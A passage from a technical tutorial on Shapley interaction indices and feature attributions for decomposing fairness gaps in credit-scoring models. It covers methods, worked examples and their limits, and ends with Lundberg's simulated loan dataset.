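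Some evidence suggests that people find the even split intuitive. Lundberg and colleagues told 34 online participants that a person's risk of disease had risen from 20 to 80 because the person had both a fever and a cough, and asked them to divide the 60-point increase between the two symptoms. The most common answer was 30 each.

Two later indices distribute the total differently. In the Shapley-Taylor index of Dhamdhere and colleagues, a feature's main effect is what it adds to the empty set. To find the interaction of a pair, the analyst puts all the features in random order, calculates $\Delta_{ij}$ for the set of features that come before both members of the pair, and averages over orders.

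Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2022), in *Faith-Shap*, start from a different property of the Shapley value. Suppose an analyst tries to approximate $v(S)$, for every $S$, by adding up one number per feature in $S$. The Shapley values are the numbers with the smallest weighted squared error, provided that the approximation is exact for the empty set and the full set. Faith-Shap adds one number per pair and fits again:

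$$\min_{e}\ \sum_{S}\mu(S)\Bigl(v(S)-e_\emptyset-\sum_{i\in S}e_i-\sum_{\{i,j\}\subseteq S}e_{ij}\Bigr)^2,\qquad \mu(S)\propto\frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{|S|}\,|S|\,(n-|S|)}$$

The weights are largest for very small and very large sets.

All three methods give parts that sum to the total, but the parts can differ between methods. Suppose a bank gives a score of 1 to applicants who meet all its conditions and 0 to everyone else. The table breaks down the score of an applicant who meets all the conditions, relative to one who meets none.

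| Method | Two conditions: main effect, pair | Three conditions: main effect, pair | Four conditions: main effect, pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP interaction values | 0, 1 | −1/6, 1/2 | −1/4, 1/3 |
| Shapley-Taylor | 0, 1 | 0, 1/3 | 0, 1/6 |
| Faith-Shap | 0, 1 | −1/6, 1/2 | −1/5, 3/10 |

Meeting a condition never lowers the score, yet two of the methods produce negative main effects. Dhamdhere and colleagues object to this in a model that adds 1 for each of three features and a further $c$ when all three are present. The SHAP main effects are then $1-c/6$, which is negative when $c$ exceeds 6. (The paper prints $1-c/3$, but with that figure the parts would not sum to the total.)

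Tsai and colleagues answer with a case where Shapley-Taylor performs badly. Eleven people work on a task that needs at least two of them. Each person on the team contributes 1, and friction within each pair reduces the total by 0.1. Shapley-Taylor gives each person a main effect of zero, because nobody achieves anything alone, and each pair an interaction of +0.1. Faith-Shap gives a main effect of 0.95 and an interaction of −0.091, close to the true 1 and −0.1. The Shapley interaction index is zero for every pair, because the benefit of reaching two people cancels the friction, so the three methods disagree on the sign of the interaction.

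An interaction index of zero can also hide strong interactions. If a bank approves anyone who meets at least two of three conditions, the Shapley interaction index is zero for every pair, as Dhamdhere and colleagues point out for majority rules in general. Any two conditions reinforce each other if the applicant fails the third and substitute for each other if the applicant meets it, and these effects average to zero. Faith-Shap also gives zero, while Shapley-Taylor gives each pair 1/3.

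The three indices disagree only when an effect involves three or more features at once, so the two-feature examples below do not depend on which index is used. For a real model with many features, an analyst should name the index, and a zero for one pair is not evidence that the model just adds the two features' effects.

### The interaction part of a gap

The step from one applicant to a gap is the same as for Shapley values. The interaction index is linear, so the group factor that Begley and colleagues apply to each applicant's score carries over to it. Averaging over all applicants gives the difference between the groups in mean interaction:

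$$\Gamma_{ij}=E[I_{ij}(X)\mid A=0]-E[I_{ij}(X)\mid A=1]$$

Here $I_{ij}(x)$ is the index for applicant $x$. The main effect of feature $i$ on the gap is its contribution $\Phi_i$ minus half the sum of its interactions. The main effects and interactions sum to the gap. Shapley-Taylor and Faith-Shap are linear too, so the same step works for them.

Let $v_{\text{gap}}(S)$ be the gap in average scores when the model receives only the features in $S$ and the analyst fills in the others. Because the index is linear, applying it directly to $v_{\text{gap}}$ gives $\Gamma_{ij}$ without computing an explanation for each applicant.

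### A gap that needs both features

Suppose a bank approves an applicant only if two yes-or-no features, $x_1$ and $x_2$, both equal 1. Applicants belong to two equally large groups, orange and blue, and in each group each feature equals 1 for half of the applicants. The two features always match in the orange group and never match in the blue group. The bank therefore approves half of the orange applicants and no blue ones, a gap of 0.5 in approval rates.

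The two features together identify an applicant's group, but either one alone gives no information about it. Across both groups combined, the four possible pairs of feature values are equally common, so the features are independent. Marginal and conditional removal therefore give the same results.

| Applicant | Group | Decision | Shapley values of $x_1$, $x_2$ | Interaction | Main effects of $x_1$, $x_2$ |
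|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1=1$, $x_2=1$ | Orange | 1 | 0.375, 0.375 | 0.25 | 0.25, 0.25 |
| $x_1=0$, $x_2=0$ | Orange | 0 | −0.125, −0.125 | 0.25 | −0.25, −0.25 |
| $x_1=1$, $x_2=0$ | Blue | 0 | 0.125, −0.375 | −0.25 | 0.25, −0.25 |
| $x_1=0$, $x_2=1$ | Blue | 0 | −0.375, 0.125 | −0.25 | −0.25, 0.25 |

Each feature's average Shapley value is 0.125 in the orange group and −0.125 in the blue group, so each contributes 0.25 to the gap. The average interaction is 0.25 in the orange group and −0.25 in the blue group, a difference of 0.5. The main effects average zero in both groups, so the interaction accounts for the whole gap. The shortcut gives the same result, since the gap is zero when the model receives either feature alone and 0.5 when it receives both.

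An additive score can have the same Shapley contributions as the approval rule. If the score is $(x_1+x_2)/2$, and each feature equals 1 for 75% of orange applicants and 25% of blue ones, the gap is again 0.5 and each feature again contributes 0.25. But removing $x_2$ affects the gap differently in the two cases. If the bank removes $x_2$ from the additive score and keeps the weight on $x_1$, half of the gap remains. If it removes $x_2$ from the approval rule and approves everyone with $x_1=1$, the gap disappears. Unlike the Shapley contributions, the interaction index distinguishes these cases.

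The bank in the first case might not know that its model contains an interaction. It could apply the same rule by computing the additive score $(x_1+x_2)/2$ and approving everyone who reaches 0.75. The interaction then comes entirely from the threshold. Both groups have an average score of 0.5, so analyzing the score would show no gap, no contributions and no interaction.

The groups still differ in how widely their scores vary. Orange scores are always 0 or 1, while every blue score is 0.5. In *Decomposing Direct and Indirect Biases in Linear Models under Demographic Parity Constraint*, Tierny, Charpentier and Hu (2025) measure this kind of difference in linear models, separating unfairness in average scores from unfairness in the spread of scores, which they call indirect structural bias. This bias arises when features vary or correlate differently across groups, even if every feature has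 the same average in each group.

The size of an interaction can depend heavily on the background data. In the earlier example, where the model requires both a steady job and a home, the gap was 0.40. With a single reference applicant who has neither, the interaction accounts for the whole gap and both main effects are zero. With all 60 orange and 40 blue applicants as the background, the interaction is −0.03, and the main effects are 0.18 for the job and 0.26 for the home. The Shapley contributions change much less, from 0.20 each to 0.16 and 0.24. The model is the same in both analyses, so a claim like "the gap is all interaction" is meaningful only if the background is specified.

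### Two proxies for the same thing

Now suppose two features are duplicates. Both equal 1 for every orange applicant and 0 for every blue applicant, and the groups are equally large. The score is $(x_1+x_2)/2$, so the gap is 1.

| Features the model receives | Gap, marginal removal | Gap, conditional removal |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| First proxy only | 0.5 | 1 |
| Second proxy only | 0.5 | 1 |
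| Both | 1 | 1 |
| Interaction | 0 | −1 |

Under marginal removal, knowing one proxy leaves the other at its average, so each proxy adds 0.5 in any order. Under conditional removal, knowing one proxy reveals the other, so the first proxy included adds 1 and the second adds nothing. Each proxy's Shapley contribution is 0.5 under both rules, but marginal removal gives two main effects of 0.5 and no interaction, while conditional removal gives two main effects of 1 and an interaction of −1.

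Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues (2024), in *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory*, derive the general result for a linear score $\beta_1x_1+\beta_2x_2$ with normally distributed features. The interaction is zero under marginal removal. Under conditional removal it is

$$-\sigma_{12}\left[\frac{\beta_2(x_1-\mu_1)}{\operatorname{Var}(X_1)}+\frac{\beta_1(x_2-\mu_2)}{\operatorname{Var}(X_2)}\right]$$

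where $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ are the features' averages and $\sigma_{12}$ is their covariance. The formula also holds for the two yes-or-no proxies. It gives −0.5 for each orange applicant and 0.5 for each blue one, which again differ by −1.

Conditional removal cannot distinguish between models that give the same output for every real person. A rule that approves only applicants with both proxies gives the same results as the average of the two proxies, because no applicant has just one. The rule's conditional interaction is therefore also −1, even though the rule multiplies the proxies and the average adds them.

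Overlap and interaction between features can cancel each other out. *Disentangling Interactions and Dependencies in Feature Attribution* (2024) analyses how well sets of features predict an outcome. It describes two ways of generating data in which each set of features has the same predictive power. Neither shows an apparent joint effect, although in one of them the features interact and depend on each other. No index computed from those predictive power values can distinguish the two cases.

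Depending on the removal rule, an interaction index may measure how the model combines two features or how much the features overlap in the population. An analyst needs marginal removal to find out whether a model's formula creates a gap by combining features, while conditional removal is better for finding proxies that repeat each other's information. Even with marginal removal, the index can still reflect some overlap, because a model trained on correlated features may learn to treat them as substitutes. Dhamdhere and colleagues suspect that this happened in their house-price model.

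### Computing the indices

Like Shapley values, exact pairwise interaction indices require the value of every subset of features, but the same values can be used for every pair. Each value is an average over background data, so one subset can require hundreds of model runs.

Tree models allow a much faster method, Lundberg and colleagues' Tree SHAP algorithm, which tracks all subsets together as it moves down each tree. It took 0.08 seconds to explain an XGBoost model with 1,000 trees and 100 features. To compute interactions, they run the algorithm twice per feature, once with that feature always known and once with it always unknown. This multiplies the work by roughly 200 in a model with 100 features.

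The algorithm can miss the interaction between duplicate proxies. Lundberg and colleagues define the values with conditional expectations, but they estimate those expectations from the share of training examples that followed each branch. Suppose the duplicate-proxy model consists of two trees, each of which splits on one proxy. When only the first proxy is known, the algorithm averages over both branches of the second tree, even though the second proxy has the same value as the first. It therefore gives an interaction of 0 instead of the −1 that the definition implies.

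For other models, analysts estimate the indices from a sample of subsets. The SHAP library offers one pairwise index, for tree models only. Muschalik and colleagues' open-source Python package, *shapiq*, can calculate 18 indices and related quantities exactly in small problems, and it has seven algorithms for approximating interactions in larger ones. It supports both marginal and conditional removal and can plot the results as a network of features, which is also useful for comparing models before and after mitigation.

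A newer method, ProxySHAP, comes from Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026), in *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*. "Proxy" here means a stand-in model and has nothing to do with protected attributes. The method has three steps:

1. It evaluates the value function on a sample of subsets.
2. It trains a tree model to predict the value of a subset from the features in it, and calculates that model's interactions exactly.
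3. Where useful, it estimates the interactions in the prediction errors and adds them as a correction.

On 54 datasets, ProxySHAP had lower errors than the previous best methods, with few sampled subsets and with many. It also works with more than 1,000 features. The correction in the third step can make the estimates worse because its own sampling error grows with the number of features, so Thies and colleagues recommend it mainly for problems with fewer than 30 features. Many of their test models were built from trees, which could favour a tree-based stand-in, but ProxySHAP kept its advantage on neural networks and other models.

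Interactions also affect the estimation of ordinary Shapley values. KernelSHAP, a common sampling method, fits a linear model to the sampled subset values. *PolySHAP* (2026) proves that if each sampled subset is paired with its complement, this linear fit accounts for all pairwise interactions without extra computation. An analyst who wants only the features' contributions to a gap therefore does not need to estimate the interactions first.

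### Effects based on variance

Some researchers apply the same indices to a different quantity. Ruess (2024), in *Fairness Analysis with Shapley-Owen Effects*, defines the value of a set of inputs as the variance in the model's output that they explain:

$$v(S)=\operatorname{Var}\bigl(E[f(X)\mid X_S]\bigr)$$

A Shapley-Owen effect is the Shapley interaction index of this function. Ruess proposes that a fairness rule should specify the sensitive inputs and limit how much variance they explain. For a protected attribute with two groups, the variance that the attribute explains alone is $p(0)\,p(1)$ times the squared gap. In the bank's original data this is $0.6\times0.4\times0.30^2=0.022$. Squaring removes the sign, so the figure does not show which group the bank favours.

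Ruess illustrates the effects with three independent inputs, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. If the first is 1, the decision equals the second, and otherwise it equals the third. A bank might decide this way if it judged existing customers by their account history and new ones by a credit report. The total variance is 1/4. The Shapley effects are 1/16 for the first input and 3/32 for each of the others. (The paper prints 1/32 for the first, but then the three would not sum to 1/4.) The pair effect is 1/16 between the first input and either of the others, and zero between the second and third.

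This zero means only that, on average, the joint effect of the second and third inputs equals the sum of their separate effects. Together the two inputs explain 1/8, half of the total variance. Ruess's conclusion that they have no effect as a pair, and that the decision is completely unbiased with respect to them, therefore does not follow from the zero.

*Fairness seen as Global Sensitivity Analysis* (2021) defines intersectional fairness as the absence of joint influence from two or more sensitive features, such as gender and ethnicity. It tests the influence of each feature alone separately, and a model can pass either test and fail the other. Fairness influence functions, a related method, use variances to divide a gap between groups among features and combinations of features.

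Variance-based interactions are also harder to interpret when features are correlated, even under marginal removal. With the two duplicate proxies, the pair effect is +1/8 under marginal removal and −1/4 under conditional removal, even though the score only adds the features. Fumagalli and colleagues found a negative effect of this kind between latitude and longitude in a model of California house prices and interpreted it as redundancy. Muschalik and colleagues use the same two features to illustrate synergy, because both are needed to give a location.

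### Interactions between identities

Feature interactions differ from interactions between identities, such as being both Black and a woman. Ruess recalls a case analysed by the legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw, in which a court dismissed a discrimination claim by Black women because the employer had hired women. The women it had hired were white, and by looking at sex and race separately, the court missed the disadvantage of people in both groups.

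A feature interaction describes how a model's output depends on two inputs, whereas an identity interaction describes how outcomes differ between people, whose identities need not be inputs. Suppose a bank's score depends only on having a steady job, and that 80% of white men, 70% of white women, 70% of Black men and 40% of Black women have one. If the effects of race and sex were additive, the figure for Black women would be 60%, so there is an identity interaction of −20 percentage points. The bank's model has no feature interactions because it uses only one feature. In the approval example with $x_1$ and $x_2$, a feature interaction accounts for the whole gap, but there is no identity interaction because there is only one protected attribute.

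In *LLM GerryMandering*, Rahul, Jalihal and colleagues (2026) looked for interactions between identity attributes in language models. They wrote 10,000 descriptions of fictional Indian people who varied in gender identity, age, sexual orientation, socioeconomic status, caste and religion, and asked 13 openly available models to answer 82 questionnaire items about each person.

Many earlier audits reported a combination of identities as intersectional if the model treated it worse than either identity alone. Rahul and colleagues show that purely additive effects can meet this standard. If a model scores women 3 points higher on anxiety and Muslims 4 points higher on depression, with no interaction between the two, a Muslim woman is 5 points from the reference person in straight-line distance across the two scales, which is further than either identity alone.

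Their method instead fits a regression with a separate effect for each identity and no interactions, then measures how far each combination of identities lies from the prediction. In the simplest balanced case, this difference has the same four-term form as $\Delta_{ij}$, with group averages in place of subset values.

On 150 artificial datasets that contained no interactions, the older standard wrongly flagged an average of 66.1 of the 738 combinations per dataset, and the new method flagged 0.09. When interactions of known size were added, the new method found 84% of them. The older standard found 32%, even with an improved significance test.

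In the 13 real models, the new method flagged an average of 3.0% of the combinations, while the older standard flagged 7.1%. The largest interactions in every model were between gender identity and sexual orientation. A further test that changed only the identities in otherwise identical descriptions confirmed this result in all 13 models and found an interaction between caste and class in 12.

The low false-positive count applies to continuous answers. When the researchers rounded the artificial answers to a questionnaire scale, the rounding created interactions, much as the bank's threshold did. The new method then produced at least one false positive in 20% of datasets, above its 5% target, although each of the other published methods did so in at least 73%. The direction of the interactions in the real models also changed with the wording of the questions. Rahul and colleagues therefore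 treat the flagged combinations as candidates for closer study and do not use them to estimate how much discrimination exists.

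## Why clean-looking attributions do not prove a model fair

An auditor may find that the protected attribute has a Shapley value of zero for every applicant, or that no feature contributes to the gap in average scores. In either case, the two groups can still have very different approval rates. Small examples with exact Shapley values are enough to prove this, so more data or better estimation would not help.

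### A protected attribute with a value of zero

In one simple case, zero Shapley values for the protected attribute do prove that a model's scores have the same distribution in every group. *Beyond Demographic Parity* (Mougan, State and colleagues, 2023) considers a linear model whose inputs include the protected attribute and are all independent of one another. It proves that the attribute's Shapley values are zero for everyone exactly when the score distributions match. Each Shapley value is the attribute's weight times the difference between the applicant's value and the average, so it is zero for everyone only if the weight is zero. The score then carries no information about the group, because the other inputs carry none.

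Real features are rarely independent. Marginal removal gives sex a value of zero in the earlier model that bases its score on income alone, although men score 0.60 higher on average. Conditional removal assigns half of that gap to sex.

Mougan and colleagues give an example in which it does not. A feature $X_1$ is equally likely to be −2, −1, 1 or 2, and the protected attribute is its square, $Z=X_2=X_1^2$, so everyone belongs to group 1 or group 4. The model reads only $X_1$ and computes $\beta_0+\beta_1x_1$. Under conditional removal, the Shapley value of the protected attribute is

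$$\phi_2=\frac{\beta_1}{2}\,E[X_1\mid X_2]$$

Positive and negative values of $X_1$ balance within each group, so the expectation and the Shapley value are both zero. Marginal removal also gives zero, because the model never uses $X_2$. But the scores still depend on the group. If $\beta_0=0$ and $\beta_1=1$, they are −1 or 1 in group 1 and −2 or 2 in group 4.

The average score is zero in both groups, so the Shapley values correctly account for the gap in averages. The disparity appears in decisions based on the score. A bank that approved everyone scoring at least 1.5 would approve half of group 4 and nobody in group 1. If the analyst explained that decision instead of the score, conditional removal would assign 0.25 of the 0.50 gap to the protected attribute, while marginal removal would still assign it none.

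Nonzero attributions do not prove that a gap exists either. Suppose a bank gives applicants 0.5 points for a high income and adds 0.3 points for women. If 80% of men and 20% of women have a high income, both groups average 0.40. Under marginal removal, income contributes 0.30 to the gap and sex contributes −0.30.

### Equal attributions for every feature

A more demanding check compares the full distribution of each feature's Shapley values in the two groups, not just the averages. Mougan and colleagues prove that this check can miss a difference between the groups' scores, even when the attributions match for every feature, and can also find differences in attributions when the scores match.

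In one example, two groups have matching attributions but different scores. The features $X_1$ and $X_2$ are fair coin flips, and the model computes $X_1-X_2$. People whose flips match form one group, and everyone else forms the other. In both groups, each feature's Shapley value is 0.5 or −0.5 with equal chance. Yet the score is always 0 in the first group and either 1 or −1 in the second, so anyone who sees a person's score can tell which group they belong to. The groups differ only in how the two Shapley values are paired, which a feature-by-feature comparison ignores.

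Matching scores with different attributions arise when two features offset each other. The model now computes $X_1+X_2$. One of the two numbers, $A$, comes from a uniform distribution between −3 and −1. The other, $B$, comes from a normal distribution with mean 2 and standard deviation 1. In one group $X_1$ is $B$ and $X_2$ is $A$, and in the other group the roles are reversed. Everyone's score is $A+B$, so the score distributions are identical. With both groups as the background, $X_1$ contributes 4 to the gap and $X_2$ contributes −4. (Mougan and colleagues subtract each group's own averages, which leaves a difference only in the shape of the distributions.)

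Whether such offsetting is a problem depends on what fairness requires. Ferrara (2026) argues in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* that it is, because a model that favours a group on one feature and penalizes it on another still subjects people to different decision logic, even if the results are equal.

### The Equal Treatment test

Mougan, Ferrara and colleagues respond to these counterexamples with a criterion they call Equal Treatment, which a model meets if an applicant's whole list of Shapley values is statistically independent of the applicant's group. The name comes from the principle in liberal political philosophy that individuals should be treated alike whatever their protected characteristics.

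Equal Treatment implies that scores have the same distribution in both groups, so approval rates are equal at every threshold. This is because if the full list of attributions is independent of the group, so is its sum, which by the efficiency axiom equals the score minus the baseline. Equal score distributions do not imply Equal Treatment, because in the offsetting example both groups have the same score distribution but different explanations.

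To test for the property, Mougan and colleagues divide the data into three parts:

1. They train the model on the first part.
2. They compute Shapley values on the second part and train another classifier, the inspector, to predict each person's group from them.
3. They measure the inspector's success on the third part.

The measure of the inspector's success is its AUC, the chance that it gives a random member of one group a higher score than a random member of the other. An inspector that has learned nothing has an AUC of 0.5, and a statistical test checks whether the observed AUC differs from 0.5 by more than chance would explain.

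A simulation with 10,000 cases varied the correlation between one feature and the protected attribute. When the outcome depended on that feature, the inspector's AUC rose steadily with the correlation. A second inspector, given only the model's scores, was less sensitive. When the outcome did not depend on the feature, the AUCs of both inspectors correctly stayed near 0.5. A third inspector, given the raw inputs, indicated unfairness even though the correlated feature was not useful to the model.

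Mougan's doctoral thesis, *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions*, extends the comparison to US census data, with four prediction tasks and nine pairs of racial groups for each. In all 36 comparisons, the inspector given the explanations had a higher AUC than the one given the scores. In 16 of them, the AUC from the scores was below 0.55, which the thesis treats as no sign of a parity violation. When the task was to predict whether a person commutes for more than 20 minutes, the AUC for the pair of Asian and Black groups was 0.502 from the scores and 0.677 from the explanations.

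A list of Shapley values determines the score, up to a constant, and contains further detail, so a higher AUC is expected in theory, but it is weaker evidence of unfairness. In an additive model under marginal removal, each Shapley value rises or falls with its feature, and the inspector learns whatever it would learn from the features that the model uses. A bank that applied one income rule to everyone would fail the test if men earned more than women. For an additive model, an inspector with better than random accuracy therefore proves only that the groups differ in the features the model uses, although Ferrara writes that it proves the model treats the groups differently.

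The result also depends on the inspector. For the same XGBoost model, the thesis reports an AUC of 0.634 with a single decision tree as the inspector and 0.821 with logistic regression. It recommends the inspector with the highest AUC, because a weak one is less likely to detect a real difference. But logistic regression only adds up weighted Shapley values, so in the coin-flip example, where only the pairing of the values differs, its AUC would be exactly 0.5. The census experiments used this kind of inspector. A low AUC therefore does not prove Equal Treatment unless the inspector can detect combinations of values.

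The choice between marginal and conditional removal made almost no difference in the thesis. For predictions of income, the AUC was 0.736 with both, and the results were equally close on the three other tasks. The thesis presents this as a sign of robustness, but the comparison covered one pair of groups and used only linear models and linear inspectors. For a linear model, the software computes both kinds of Shapley value as weighted sums of the features. A linear inspector can therefore extract much the same information from either, though tree models could behave differently.

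The test does not require true outcomes, so a bank can use it without knowing whether refused applicants would have repaid. But without true outcomes, the test cannot detect unequal error rates. A model can satisfy Equal Treatment and still violate equalized odds, for example by making more mistakes in one group than in the other.

### Scores, decisions and thresholds

The two-feature bank from the previous section scores applicants with $(x_1+x_2)/2$. Both groups have the same average score, so there is no gap to attribute to any feature or interaction. But with an approval threshold of 0.75, the groups' approval rates differ by 50 percentage points.

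Explaining the decision instead of the score reveals the gap, but only for one threshold, and the same score can favour either group depending on the threshold. If the bank lowered the threshold to 0.4, it would approve every blue applicant, since they all score 0.5, but still only half of the orange applicants. The gap would then be −0.5, and each feature's contribution would change from 0.25 to −0.25.

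Lenders often assess a score before anyone has chosen a threshold. Researchers at the US lender Discover developed a method for this situation, which Miroshnikov, Kotsiopoulos and colleagues (2020) present in *Wasserstein-based fairness interpretability framework for machine learning models*. They measure the gap with the Wasserstein distance described earlier. If $D(t)$ is the gap in approval rates at threshold $t$, then

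$$W_1=\int |D(t)|\,dt\qquad\text{and}\qquad E[f(X)\mid A=0]-E[f(X)\mid A=1]=\int D(t)\,dt$$

The distance adds up the sizes of the gaps at all thresholds, regardless of which group they favour. The difference in average scores adds up the same gaps with their signs, so gaps in opposite directions can cancel. In the two-feature example, $D(t)$ is −0.5 for thresholds between 0 and 0.5 and +0.5 for thresholds between 0.5 and 1, so the distance is 0.5 but the difference in average scores is zero.

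Miroshnikov and colleagues also divide the distance into two parts, one favouring each group. Here both parts are 0.25. In their own example, a risk score's only input varies more in one group than in the other, so some thresholds favour one group and some favour the other.

They propose two methods for attributing the distance to features. The simpler one computes, for each feature, the Wasserstein distance between the two groups' distributions of Shapley values. These distances generally do not add up to the distance between the scores. The other method calculates the distance when the model uses only the features in a set $S$, then applies the Shapley value to those distances, which guarantees that the attributions add up to the correct total.

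The two methods give opposite answers in the examples above, under marginal removal:

| Example | Distance between the groups' scores | Separate distance for each feature | Shapley division of the distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-feature bank score | 0.5 | 0 and 0 | 0.25 and 0.25 |
| Offsetting features, $X_1+X_2$ | 0 | About 4 and 4 | 0 and 0 |

Measuring a distance for each feature separately does not detect a disparity that needs both features. The Shapley division detects it but does not show the two large differences that cancel in the offsetting example. A pairwise interaction index applied to the same distances would show them, because each feature alone produces a distance of about 4 and the two together produce none, so their interaction is about −8.

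The Wasserstein distance also has limits. It gives equal weight to all thresholds, including those no bank would use, and it depends on the scale of the scores. Doubling every score would double the distance without changing any applicant's rank. Miroshnikov and colleagues consider this sensitivity desirable because they want to measure how far apart the scores are. But for a bank that has already fixed its threshold, the gap in decisions is more relevant.

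### Background data

Even when an analyst explains the right quantity, how that quantity is divided among features depends on choices made outside the model. The earlier model, which approves only applicants with both a steady job and a home, has a gap of 0.40. The table shows how the features' contributions change with the background used for marginal removal.

| Background | Steady job | Home |
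|---|---|---|
| One applicant with neither | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| One applicant with a job but no home | 0 | 0.40 |
| One applicant with a home but no job | 0.40 | 0 |
| All 60 orange and 40 blue applicants | 0.16 | 0.24 |

The contribution of a steady job ranges from none of the gap to all of it depending on the reference applicant, even though the model, the applicants and the decisions stay the same. If the reference applicant has a job, an applicant's own job record can lower the score but never raise it. In this example, it lowers the average score by the same amount in both groups, so it contributes nothing to the gap. An auditor who saw only this result might conclude that employment had nothing to do with the disparity.

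The right background depends on the question. A single reference applicant suits a single comparison, such as how the groups differ from a typical approved borrower, while the full applicant pool suits a question about the population the bank serves. If a feature's contribution is close to zero, recalculating it with a different background is an easy way to check whether that result depends on the background.

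### Correlated features

When two features carry the same information, a model can use either one without changing anybody's score. In the earlier example, the score is the average of two duplicate proxies. If the developer uses the first proxy alone as the score, every applicant keeps the same score and the gap remains 1, but under marginal removal the second proxy's contribution falls from 0.5 to zero. If the second feature were the protected attribute itself, the new model would appear to have stopped using it, which would be literally true.

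Conditional removal gives each feature 0.5 for both models, because it depends only on scores that real applicants receive. Miroshnikov and colleagues prove more generally that if two models give nearly the same scores to real applicants, their conditional attributions are nearly the same. Marginal attributions have no such guarantee when features are correlated, since they also depend on the model's output for combinations of features that never occur.

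Conditional attributions can give credit to a feature that the model never uses, so reporting both conditional and marginal attributions is more informative than choosing one, particularly if they disagree about the protected attribute.

### Feature encoding

Attributions also depend on how a dataset represents a feature. Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025), in *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, studied this with census data from Virginia. For one person whom a model placed in the lower income class, age was the most important feature when the data recorded it in years. When the researchers grouped ages into 12 intervals and kept the model fixed, age fell to fifth place.

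In a larger experiment, the model was retrained on each version of the data. For some people, age then moved by as many as 20 places in the ranking, which counted each category of a feature such as occupation as a separate column. Retraining also changes the model, which may rely on age less when ages are coarser, so these shifts do not isolate how unstable the explanation of a single model is. The effect also varied between age groups, so a change of encoding may distort comparisons between groups as well as individual explanations.

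Software often stores a categorical feature as several yes-or-no columns, one per category, and assigns a Shapley value to each. Hwang and colleagues add these values to measure the total effect of race, but the sum can depend on the number of columns when features interact. Suppose the job-and-home model stores home ownership in two columns, "owner" and "not an owner", and checks both before it approves anyone. This changes no real applicant's decision. With a reference applicant who has neither a job nor a home, however, each of the three columns now contributes one third of the 0.40 gap, so home ownership receives 0.27 in total and the job 0.13, where previously each received 0.20.

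Treating all columns of one feature as a single player fixes this last problem, because the columns are then always known or unknown together. The analyst must still decide how finely to group ages and which racial categories to combine. Because so many choices affect the result, explanations supplied by the party under audit can mislead.

### Justification and cause

Suppose an analyst has made all these choices carefully and finds that home ownership contributes 0.12 to a gap in average scores, as in the earlier additive example. In one town, owners repay their loans more often than tenants with the same income. In another, owning a home has no bearing on repayment, and fewer blue applicants own one because lenders refused their families mortgages for decades. If the model and the distribution of features are the same in both towns, the attributions are too, even though the case for using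 home ownership is much stronger in the first.

Measures of the gap itself have the same limitation. Ferrara gives the example of a model whose output correlates with gender because gender correlates with education, which may be a legitimate criterion for the task. Forcing parity between the groups could then make the model less useful. A model may also look fair on average and still rank women below men with identical qualifications.

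Ferrara describes a test for separating these cases when the rankings come from a model that the auditor cannot inspect. The auditor removes from both the ranking and the protected attribute everything that the relevant features predict, then checks whether the remainders are still associated. This can detect unequal treatment of similar people. But somebody first has to decide which features are relevant, and disputes about fairness are often about that choice.

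Attributions do not identify causes either. Researchers sometimes call marginal removal "interventional", which sounds causal, but the intervention only changes an entry in the model's input. Replacing a low income with a high one in the data shows how the model's output changes, not what would have happened if the applicant had earned more, since a higher income might also have led to lower debts or a different address.

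Fragkathoulas and colleagues distinguish observational criteria of fairness, which depend only on the distribution of the data, from causal criteria, which also require knowledge of how the data came about. Counterfactual fairness, a causal criterion, requires that a person would have received the same decision if they had belonged to another group and everything that follows from group membership had changed accordingly.

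A causal path decomposition divides the gap among the paths by which group membership affects the decision. In the earlier example, the model scores people by income alone, and 80% of men and 20% of women have a high income. Suppose a reliable study shows that 40% of women would have a high income if they worked in the same occupations as men but were otherwise paid as they are now. Then 0.20 of the 0.60 gap comes through occupation and 0.40 through other paths, such as lower pay for the same work.

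Shapley values cannot produce this division from the model and the data alone. Marginal removal assigns the whole gap to income. Adding occupation to the list of features would not help, because marginal removal would give it zero as a feature the model does not use. Conditional removal could give occupation a share, but that share would reflect how well occupation predicts the score, not how women's incomes would change if they had different jobs.

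A path decomposition relies on assumptions that the data may not be able to confirm. The analyst needs a diagram of which factors influence which others, and must have measured the important common causes. If region affects both occupation and pay and the data omit it, the estimates for the two routes may be wrong. When routes interact, the split can also depend on the order of the calculation. If women's pay falls furthest behind men's in the best-paid occupations, equalizing occupations first gives a different answer from equalizing pay first.

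Even with a correct decomposition, people must still judge which parts of the gap are acceptable. One person may regard women's concentration in lower-paid occupations as the result of free choice and accept that part of the gap, while another may see it as the product of earlier discrimination and reject it. They could agree on every number, including the 0.20, and still disagree about whether the bank's model is fair.

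## Tests on simulated credit data with known sources of bias

On real data, nobody knows how much of a gap between men and women comes from income or payment history, so a list of contributions cannot be checked against a correct answer. In a simulation, a researcher writes the rules that generate the data, puts an error into one of them, and sees whether the explanation identifies it.

A researcher who simulates data knows how they were generated, but a model trained on them may learn something different. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) distinguishes the features responsible for the outcome from those that influence the model's prediction. An imperfect model can fail to use a feature that causes the outcome or rely on an irrelevant one. *XAI-Units* (2025) therefore warns that "true" contributions derived from synthetic data may not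 hold for a trained model.

### Lundberg's loan simulation

Lundberg built a credit simulation in 2020, and SHAP's documentation still includes it with the full code. It creates 10,000 applicants, about half of them women. Each applicant has four hidden qualities (income stability, income amount, spending restraint and consistency), each set to a random number between 0 and 1. Multiplying the four numbers gives a score for how good a customer the applicant is, and the 40% with the lowest scores default. Sex doesn't affect these numbers, so men and women default at the same rate, apart from chance.

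The model sees only four features that depend on the hidden qualities:

- Job history rises with income stability.
- Reported income follows income amount, with some random error.
- Credit inquiries, which are lenders' requests to see an applicant's record, rise with income amount and fall with spending restraint.
- Late payments fall with consistency and, more weakly, with income stability.

An XGBoost model predicts default from these features. Lundberg measures the gap as women's average log-odds of default minus men's, so a positive gap means women look riskier. The SHAP values use marginal removal, with 100 sampled applicants as the background.

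| Scenario | Error in the data | Women's predicted risk compared with men's | Features that contribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | None | No clear difference | None |
| B | Women's income reported too low | Higher | Reported income |
| C | Women's late payments under-counted | Lower | Late payments |
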